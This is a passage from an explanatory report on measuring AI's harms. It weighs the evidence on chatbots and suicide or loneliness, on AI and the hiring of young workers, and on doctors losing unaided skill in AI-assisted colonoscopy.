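Tests of products for teenagers have been less favourable. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's charity Common Sense Media, reports that testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, adds that the chatbot did not consistently suggest a crisis line.

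A typical chatbot reply to a suicidal user was probably better at the end of 2025 than at the start. The evidence does not establish how much better, or how many people were harmed or helped.

### What randomised trials have found

A randomised trial avoids most confounding, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. But suicide is too rare for a trial of practical size to detect a change in its rate. In the first section's invented country, the product raised a risk from 10 to 11.5 per 100,000 a year. A trial would need to follow about 7.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Researchers therefore measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness.

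*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. The team randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. It asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed to have some advantages over text, but these advantages faded among heavy users.

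The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it rather than being randomly assigned a duration, so the explanation may be that lonely people talked to it for longer. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare different kinds of use but couldn't compare users with non-users.

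*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, but the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

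This is reasonable evidence against a large short-term effect on the average person. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and a much smaller effect would matter across hundreds of millions of users.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, by adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. Participants then talked to it in 20 sessions. The effects did not increase linearly with the chatbot's eagerness, and a moderately eager chatbot was the most appealing. A month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. An experiment like this could help a company decide how friendly to make a product, but it provides little evidence about effects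 over several years.

### Do chatbots cause distress, or does distress lead people to chatbots?

Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from April and May 2025 in which 52 per cent of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, which are designed for conversations that feel personal, and 12 per cent used them specifically for emotional support. If these teenagers were lonelier than others, a survey taken at one time could not show whether the loneliness or the use of AI companions came first. If the loneliness came first, the link would be reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause.

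There is good evidence that distress leads people to chatbots. In a US survey, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, 24 per cent of adults used language models for their mental health, and these users had poorer mental health and quality of life than the other adults surveyed. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked people's conversations to their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health made up 5.7 per cent of conversations among those with at least moderate symptoms and 3.1 per cent among the others. Loneliness or isolation made up 2.2 per cent and 0.8 per cent respectively. A company that looked only at its conversation logs would find that distressed people use its product differently, even if the product had no effect on them.

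Studies that follow people over time can show whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a change in connection. Both effects could be real, which would create a vicious circle. But the evidence that chatbot use worsens loneliness rests on one question, and Folk and Dunn urged caution because the analysis was exploratory, as PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* notes.

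*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because users spent less time with other people. The study began with 1,182 people, but only 439 responded about a year later. If those who had become happier were less likely to respond, the harm would look larger than it was. The researchers used a statistical correction for these losses, but it depends on assumptions about the people who did not respond. Of the 439 who did, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the results were similar without them.

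A study of people who used the companion app Replika compared their Reddit posts with those of similar people over time. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. In separate interviews, however, users often said they had turned to an AI companion after a bereavement or breakup. Such an event could lead someone to start using the app and also cause the later distress. Even if two people's earlier posts looked alike, one could have just gone through a breakup while the other had not.

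### A cohort of teenagers

Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would deal with some of these problems. Researchers would recruit people aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, and measure their chatbot use for 12 months with questionnaires and app logs. The outcome would be a new episode of depression, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would also record mental health at the start, family circumstances, social media use and friendships, so that they could compare teenagers who were similar in these respects.

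Mood and chatbot use can affect each other repeatedly, and a study's design has to allow for this. Low mood in March may lead a teenager to use a chatbot more in April, so a fair comparison has to take March's mood into account. But heavy use in February may have caused that low mood, and treating it as if it were only a pre-existing difference between teenagers would hide part of the harm. One remedy is to give each person a weight for each month, based on how likely their level of use was given everything recorded up to then. This separates the two effects if the study has recorded the important influences.

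Such a cohort would be large but feasible. If 10 per cent of non-users became depressed in a year, the study would need about 6,700 users and as many non-users for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent higher risk among users. Finding comparable non-users may be harder, because two-thirds of American teenagers have already used chatbots. Excluding people with earlier depression makes it easier to tell whether chatbot use or depression came first, but it leaves out many of the people for whom a bad reply might be most dangerous.

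Parikh and colleagues add that the chatbot itself may change between measurements. Such changes complicate a cohort study, but they can also create natural experiments. For example, ChatGPT's teen mode launched in August 2026 for users the system judges to be under 18. If OpenAI gave researchers the data, they could compare users just below and just above that age, before and after the launch, to test whether the new safeguards made a difference.

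Jared Moore, who had tested chatbots with invented messages from distressed users, became convinced that simulations were not enough, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. With logs of real conversations, researchers can see whether the person or the chatbot first steered the conversation towards a delusion. If they linked the logs to a survey or medical records, they could also see what happened to the person afterwards.

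### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it, a substantial difference. People on a waiting list know they are not getting treatment, which can exaggerate a benefit. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot that nobody supervises.

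General chatbots may also help in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. This is compatible with the less favourable studies, since a chatbot could comfort a lonely person at first and still make them less likely to see friends later.

The alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. According to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), chatbots appeal to people in a crisis because they are accessible, anonymous and always available when human services are in short supply. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35 per cent of US adults under 50 reported using AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. If even a small share of these people would otherwise have had nobody to talk to, the benefit could be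 large.

Such benefits would be as hard to see as diffuse harms. If a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend instead of attempting suicide, no incident database records it. Benefits can also hide harms. If a chatbot's users all started with the same risk of suicide, and it raised that risk by 30 per cent for a third of them and lowered it by 15 per cent for the rest, the overall rate would not change. Regulators would need separate rates by age, earlier illness and amount of use to find the group it was harming.

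### What death records can capture

A death certificate can record that someone died by suicide, the method, and the person's age, sex and usual occupation. The standard American form has no field for AI use, and the international classification of causes of death has no code for it. As in the 1839 dispute over starvation, recording the immediate cause leaves out whatever raised the risk.

Coroners and medical examiners can find out more by reading messages on a phone and speaking to relatives, and may describe the circumstances in their reports. The US National Violent Death Reporting System already combines such reports with death certificates and police records, and codes circumstances such as relationship problems and lost jobs. It could record chatbot use in the same way. But investigators will find chatbot use only if they look for it. They may be unable to unlock the phone, or the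 conversations may have been deleted. Chatbot companies are also unlikely to volunteer the conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Families who sue can obtain more evidence, and their lawsuits can show in detail how a chatbot behaved in a particular case. By February 2026, a California court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often such cases occur, however, because relatives must first discover the conversations, suspect the chatbot and find a lawyer.

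Better records would also need careful interpretation, because the number of suicides among AI users could be alarming without showing that AI caused any of them. If 57 per cent of Americans use generative AI and it has no effect on suicide, about 28,000 of the roughly 49,000 Americans who die by suicide each year will have been users.

A case-control study would address this by asking the same questions about similar people who are alive. If users had a 15 per cent higher risk, they would make up about 60 per cent of suicides instead of 57 per cent. Detecting that difference would require studying about 3,300 suicides and as many living people, far fewer than the millions needed for a trial. The study would still have to deal with reverse causation, and relatives may not know what the dead person told a chatbot. Company logs would be more reliable, if the law allowed researchers to link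 them to death records safely.

National totals already provide a little evidence. The United States had slightly fewer suicides in 2025, by the provisional count, than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. If chatbots had raised the risk by 15 per cent for 57 per cent of the population, the total should have risen by 8 or 9 per cent, unless other causes had declined by a similar amount. An average harm of that size therefore seems unlikely. But the totals cannot rule out a serious harm to a small group, because doubling the risk for 1 per cent of the population would raise the total by only 1 per cent.

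### What California's operators must report

California's SB 243 is one of the few laws to require regular reporting of figures on chatbots and suicide. The law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT may meet this definition, since it can do all of these things. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, some video game characters and some voice assistants.

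An operator must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts among users
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions

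The office must publish data from the reports, which must not include users' personal information. This improves on occasional voluntary disclosures because every operator will have to provide a figure every year.

But the figure counts notices, and one person may receive many. The reports don't include the number of users or conversations, so nobody could calculate a rate from them alone. The count also depends on how well a chatbot detects distress. A chatbot that never detected it would issue no referrals, and its users could appear healthier than those of other chatbots, while an operator that improved its detection would seem to have a growing problem.

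According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill would also have required operators to report how often users or chatbots raised suicidal thoughts, and to submit to regular outside audits. The final law still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it limits the report to the three listed items, so operators don't have to publish how often they detect suicidal thoughts.

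## AI and the employment of young workers

Researchers can use excellent records on employment, whereas chatbot companies hold most of the data on chatbots and mental health. Payrolls, tax registers and labour surveys count workers by age, industry and often occupation. Economists still disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find a first job. The best-known American study, which used one payroll company's records, found a wide and growing employment gap between young workers in jobs that AI could do and young workers in other jobs. Economists dispute what caused the gap and whether it is as large outside those records.

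### A 19 per cent shortfall

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's anonymised records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper sorts workers into six age groups, the youngest being 22 to 25, and occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

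Their main exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It counts as half if that would require extra software built around the model. Software development and customer service score high, and construction scores low. The score measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

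| Occupations of workers aged 22 to 25 | Share of the age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57% | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

If the AI-exposed jobs held by young workers had grown as fast as the others, there would now be 110 for every 100 in November 2022. There are 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than 110. Older workers had no comparable gap.

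This decline is almost invisible in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their job losses in exposed occupations equal at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs. Employment rose by 6 per cent across the whole sample, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed group of occupations.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Increased dismissals don't explain it, since young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job in both kinds of occupation, and the drop was at least as large where exposure was highest. Base pay hardly differed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. A fall in hiring is a good example of a diffuse harm because applicants can't know that a firm would have advertised another job if it had not bought an AI system.

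The 19 per cent figure is not an estimate of the jobs AI destroyed. Some young people who could not find exposed jobs probably took less exposed ones, which would raise employment in the comparison group. If these people accounted for all the growth in less exposed jobs, employment in both groups would otherwise have stayed level, and the shortfall in exposed jobs would be 11 per cent.

The study's headline figure is also now calculated differently. The earlier figures, 13 per cent with data up to July 2025 and 16 per cent in the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), came from a regression that compared workers within the same firm. The 19 per cent is a simple comparison of growth rates. By that measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer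 the simple measure because it requires no modelling choices, which is reasonable for tracking a trend. But they acknowledge that the within-firm results changed more when they improved their data processing, and that the precision of those results varies between samples. The within-firm regression, which is the stricter test, therefore gives weaker support than it seemed to in 2025.

### What other records show

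Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used US records that link employers to their workers, and measured exposure by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Their hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because hires were being divided by a smaller number of young workers. An industry with 100 young workers that hires 30 a year has a hiring rate of 30 per cent. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 26, the rate is still about 30 per cent, although four fewer people a year get jobs.

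In October 2026, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment had changed no differently at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms.

Other researchers have found little effect on employment or unemployment. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was widely used, and exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. The lab still found no clear link in an analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*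 (2026).

A change confined to young workers would barely affect the overall mix of occupations. In the ADP figures, the share of young people's jobs that are exposed to AI fell from 57 to about 52 per cent. If young people are a tenth of the workforce and nothing else changes, that fall shifts the overall mix by only half a percentage point. The lab's result is therefore weak evidence against a harm to new entrants, though it is good evidence against mass displacement.

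Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied new entrants directly, using June to August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees.

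Official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work, and Ozimek and Goldschlag, in *AI and Young Adult Jobs*, warn against relying on it alone. Fairlie and Wu therefore added graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but the adjusted rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. Their result does not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, even though ADP's records could show the missing programming job.

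The most detailed data on actual use come from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked large surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. The late 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users, and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, and ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent after two years. This also held for heavy users and early-career jobs.

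Such precise results make it unlikely that chatbot adoption quickly reduced pay or hours at Danish workplaces. They are less informative about a change that affects a whole occupation. If firms that have not adopted AI also postpone hiring because they expect to need fewer juniors, adopters and non-adopters will look alike, just as ambient exposure hides harm when researchers compare users with non-users. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) did find a difference in the United States. Using résumés and job adverts covering nearly 62 million workers, they found that junior employment fell sharply from early 2023 in firms that had advertised for people to integrate AI into their work, compared with firms that had not. The adopters chose to use AI, so they may have differed from non-adopters in other ways.

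### Where to start the clock

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure change from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the downturn started earlier. In more than 238 million American job adverts, they found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Harvard economist David Deming makes a similar point about junior hiring in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

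Firms would also have needed time to replace people with AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that nearly half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release the business version of ChatGPT until that August, and at the end of the year fewer than 6 per cent of large firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI to produce goods or services. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in showing that AI has not put people out of work, but anyone can check these dates.

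Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded much of this in a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they allowed for each firm's overall hiring, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, so they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. A decline that began in 2024 fits the spread of AI in business much better than one that began as soon as ChatGPT was released. It also means that the striking match with ChatGPT's release in the original charts is poor evidence that AI caused the decline. The same doubt applies to the immediate fall in hiring that Tucker found.

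Exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic because many could be done from home, so the later decline may have been just the end of a boom. A longer series helps to test this. The table compares the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms that ADP's records cover from 2018.

| Starting point | Relative change by mid-2026, in percentage points |
|---|---|
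| 2018–19 | about −17 |
| Mid-2020, the pandemic peak | about −30 |
| November 2022 | about −18 |

Measuring from the peak would exaggerate the decline, since about 13 of the 30 points only reversed the boom. By November 2022, however, exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position. If the boom had been the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

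### Interest rates, remote work and degrees

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates quickly in March 2022, just as job adverts started to fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the rate rises are a more likely cause of the fall than AI. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. These industries employ about 38 per cent of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less than 2 per cent of those in the least exposed.

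They also explain how a general hiring freeze could look as if it targeted young workers. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every older group would stay the same size, because younger colleagues would replace those who left it. In the adverts, junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as they would in a general freeze.

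This is a strong objection to treating stable employment among older workers as proof that AI harms only the young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, exposed and unexposed jobs depend more equally on new hires. Ageing could also explain the gap only if hiring had fallen further in exposed jobs, and that fall would itself need an explanation.

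Both sides cite the same research on interest rates, by Gregor Zens and colleagues (2020). Iscenko and Curto Millet conclude from it that monetary policy hits workers with easily automated tasks hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data to score how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, and found that jobs more exposed to AI were less sensitive on average. But those scores rely on data from before 2020, do not distinguish young workers from old, and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, such as construction, so they may miss how the rate rises of 2022 affected software firms. Tucker's estimate is more useful because it puts a limit on the effect. Interest rates could explain a substantial share of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, but no more than a quarter.

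Statistical controls can test several of these explanations, just as standardisation tests whether age explains a difference in death rates. The next table again compares the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Difference between occupations that the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
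| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Controlling for degrees halves the gap. With all three controls, the uncertainty range is about −19 to +3 points, so the data are compatible with either a large effect or none.

Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates' jobs declined. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or graduates had trouble finding work for some other reason unrelated to AI, education is a confounder and the smaller, adjusted figure is better. But if AI is replacing the knowledge people learn from books and courses, as it may be, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The records can't easily settle the matter, because no more than 35 per cent of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations, which leaves almost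 no unexposed graduate jobs for comparison. Among occupations with few graduates, however, exposed jobs declined while the least exposed grew, so education can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence on remote work is also mixed. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) used online profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as ADP's records allowed, and the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. The AI and remote-work explanations may overlap, since firms that were used to remote work may also have adopted AI sooner.

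CIO Dive reports a third view from the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, who describe an economy in which firms keep their existing workers but hire few new ones. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. If they are right, AI is a secondary cause of the rise, and it works by raising employers' requirements as well as by replacing workers.

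### Possible use and actual use

An occupation's exposure score stays the same whether every firm uses AI or none does. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring use. It estimates how many conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, involve each occupation's tasks, and separates conversations in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it.

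Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these measures with employment. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automation share was one standard deviation higher. The effect shrank with age. Use that helped people with their work had no such link with young people's employment, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. This is some of the best evidence that AI is a cause, because interest rates would not obviously affect jobs in which people delegate to a chatbot differently from jobs in which they work alongside one.

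This evidence is still indirect. The index covers one company's product, and a conversation about accounting may come from a student or a small business owner rather than an accounting firm. Claude classifies the conversations. The decline was also largest in states where Claude use was highest relative to the labour force, at about 19 per cent for young workers in the most exposed occupations. But these states may have more technology firms, which had other reasons to cut hiring.

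Linking each firm's AI use to its own payroll would be better. Researchers can't do this with ADP's records, the largest American source, because ADP removes the firms' names. It is possible in Denmark, where the statistical office can link survey answers to registers.

### One company's clients

ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers. The study's firms are larger than average, with too many in manufacturing and wholesale and too few in retail and restaurants. They also employ more people in exposed occupations. The study follows a fixed set of firms, which leaves out new ones, so if young programmers had moved from large companies to start-ups, it would record the jobs lost but not the jobs gained.

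Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* contrasts the payroll study with a CPS-based study that found unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. The CPS represents the whole population but has far fewer people in each group than the payroll data. Suppose a survey finds 400 young workers in exposed jobs each month. Chance alone would commonly shift that count by 5 per cent. The difference between two separate samples would commonly vary by about 7 per cent, so a real decline of 10 per cent would be hard to confirm.

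The American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, allows a better check. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was −13.2 percentage points in ADP's records but only −2.2 in the survey. The survey's range of uncertainty, −5.5 to +1.1 points, excludes ADP's figure by a wide margin, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

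| Sector | Gap in ADP's records | Gap in the government survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources give similar results for the offices where people would most expect AI to replace junior staff, but they differ on schools, hospitals and government. Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimated immigration in 2024 and advised users to compare rates rather than totals. Without the survey's population weights, the overall gap is 4.7 points. The decline is probably real in business and professional services, but the evidence does not justify applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country.

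### Asking employers

Firms in New York with 50 or more employees must notify the state of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. A firm that ticks it must name the technology. In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

If every answer were honest and complete, zero out of 160 would mean automation probably contributed to fewer than 2 per cent of these layoffs. That is hard to believe, because the question covers any kind of automation, not just AI. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* suggests firms fear for their reputations. Managers may also not know whether automation played a part, since a company can take years to reorganise its work around a new technology.

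Firms have the opposite incentive when they speak to investors, because blaming AI for layoffs can make a company look modern instead of badly managed. Critics call this AI washing. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that some cuts linked to AI seem to have other motives, such as freeing cash to invest in AI or reversing over-hiring during the pandemic. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those jobs were cut because of AI and how many to reduce bureaucracy, and Amazon's managers may not be able to either.

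In Congress, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed a national version on 5 November 2025. Under the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, large firms and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. The Senate referred the bill to its labour committee. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026. Of the AI bills that Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows, it lists only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images, as having become law by 3 August. The jobs bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

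A count of layoffs would miss most of the effect that the payroll studies describe. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise reports that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. The Senate bill would improve on a layoff count by also asking about posts that employers left unfilled because of AI, but the answers would still depend on employers' opinions about what they would have done without AI. Employers could report hires by age and occupation, and whether they use AI for the work, without giving such an opinion, and statisticians could then compare firms.

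### The independence of the statistical office

Response rates are falling in the surveys that could be used to check private data. About 90 per cent of households approached for the Current Population Survey (CPS) took part in the early 2010s, but fewer than 70 per cent did in 2025. In the survey of employers that produces the monthly jobs figure, the response rate fell from about 60 per cent before the pandemic to about 43 per cent. Smaller samples make estimates for young workers less precise. The estimates may also become biased if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue, and weighting can correct only for differences that statisticians know about.

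Early estimates from incomplete answers need correcting, and in 2025 a correction cost the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics her job. On 1 August the bureau cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours and alleged, without evidence, that officials had rigged the figures. Revisions are routine, because the bureau publishes its first estimate before many employers have replied, then updates it twice. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. (McEntarfer is also a labour economist, and Iscenko and Curto Millet cite her research on how slowdowns hurt young workers' careers.)

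The dismissal did not visibly change the figures. Five weeks later, under an acting commissioner, the bureau revised June again and reported that the country had lost 13,000 jobs that month. But if the head of a statistical office can be fired over an unwelcome number, the office has a reason to delay corrections, and readers have a reason to doubt its good news. This matters for measuring AI's effect on jobs because the evidence depends on small differences and repeated revisions. A government could object to a reported decline in junior jobs if it wanted to promote AI, or to a report of no effect if it wanted to restrict AI.

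Private data can't replace an independent office. ADP supports the Stanford lab that ran the payroll study and may review papers to protect confidential information. Google employs two of the study's main critics, and Anthropic supplies the index of AI use. None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, but each company decides what outsiders can see. In 2025, ADP stopped giving the Federal Reserve payroll data that its economists had used for years.

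Independence also requires dependable funding. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 stopped the household survey, and the bureau could not collect the missing answers afterwards. As a result, the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

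## Loss of skill and learning when AI use becomes general

Economists can keep measuring young workers' employment as AI spreads, because payroll records include these workers whether or not their employers use it. Unaided skill is harder to track because it can be observed only while people still work without AI. Once a tool is in general use, records of unaided work stop, and researchers can no longer find people who have never relied on it. Evidence of lost skill may therefore never arrive, whereas in the Collingridge dilemma evidence of a technology's harms is only delayed.

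In a hypothetical hospital, doctors find growths in 28 per cent of bowel examinations. The hospital buys software that adds eight percentage points to the doctors' own detection rate, and uses it in every examination. Over several years, the doctors' own rate falls to 22 per cent. The hospital's records show a combined rate of 30 per cent, two points higher than before the software, so the six-point fall in the doctors' own rate goes unnoticed.

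### Four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that doctors can lose skill in this way comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

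*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the software. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

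| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

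Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. Their explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the Polish study's data, which don't include how long doctors inspected the bowel or where they looked.

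The strongest objections concern workload and the mix of patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, although the suspension also freed some time. Patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer growths.

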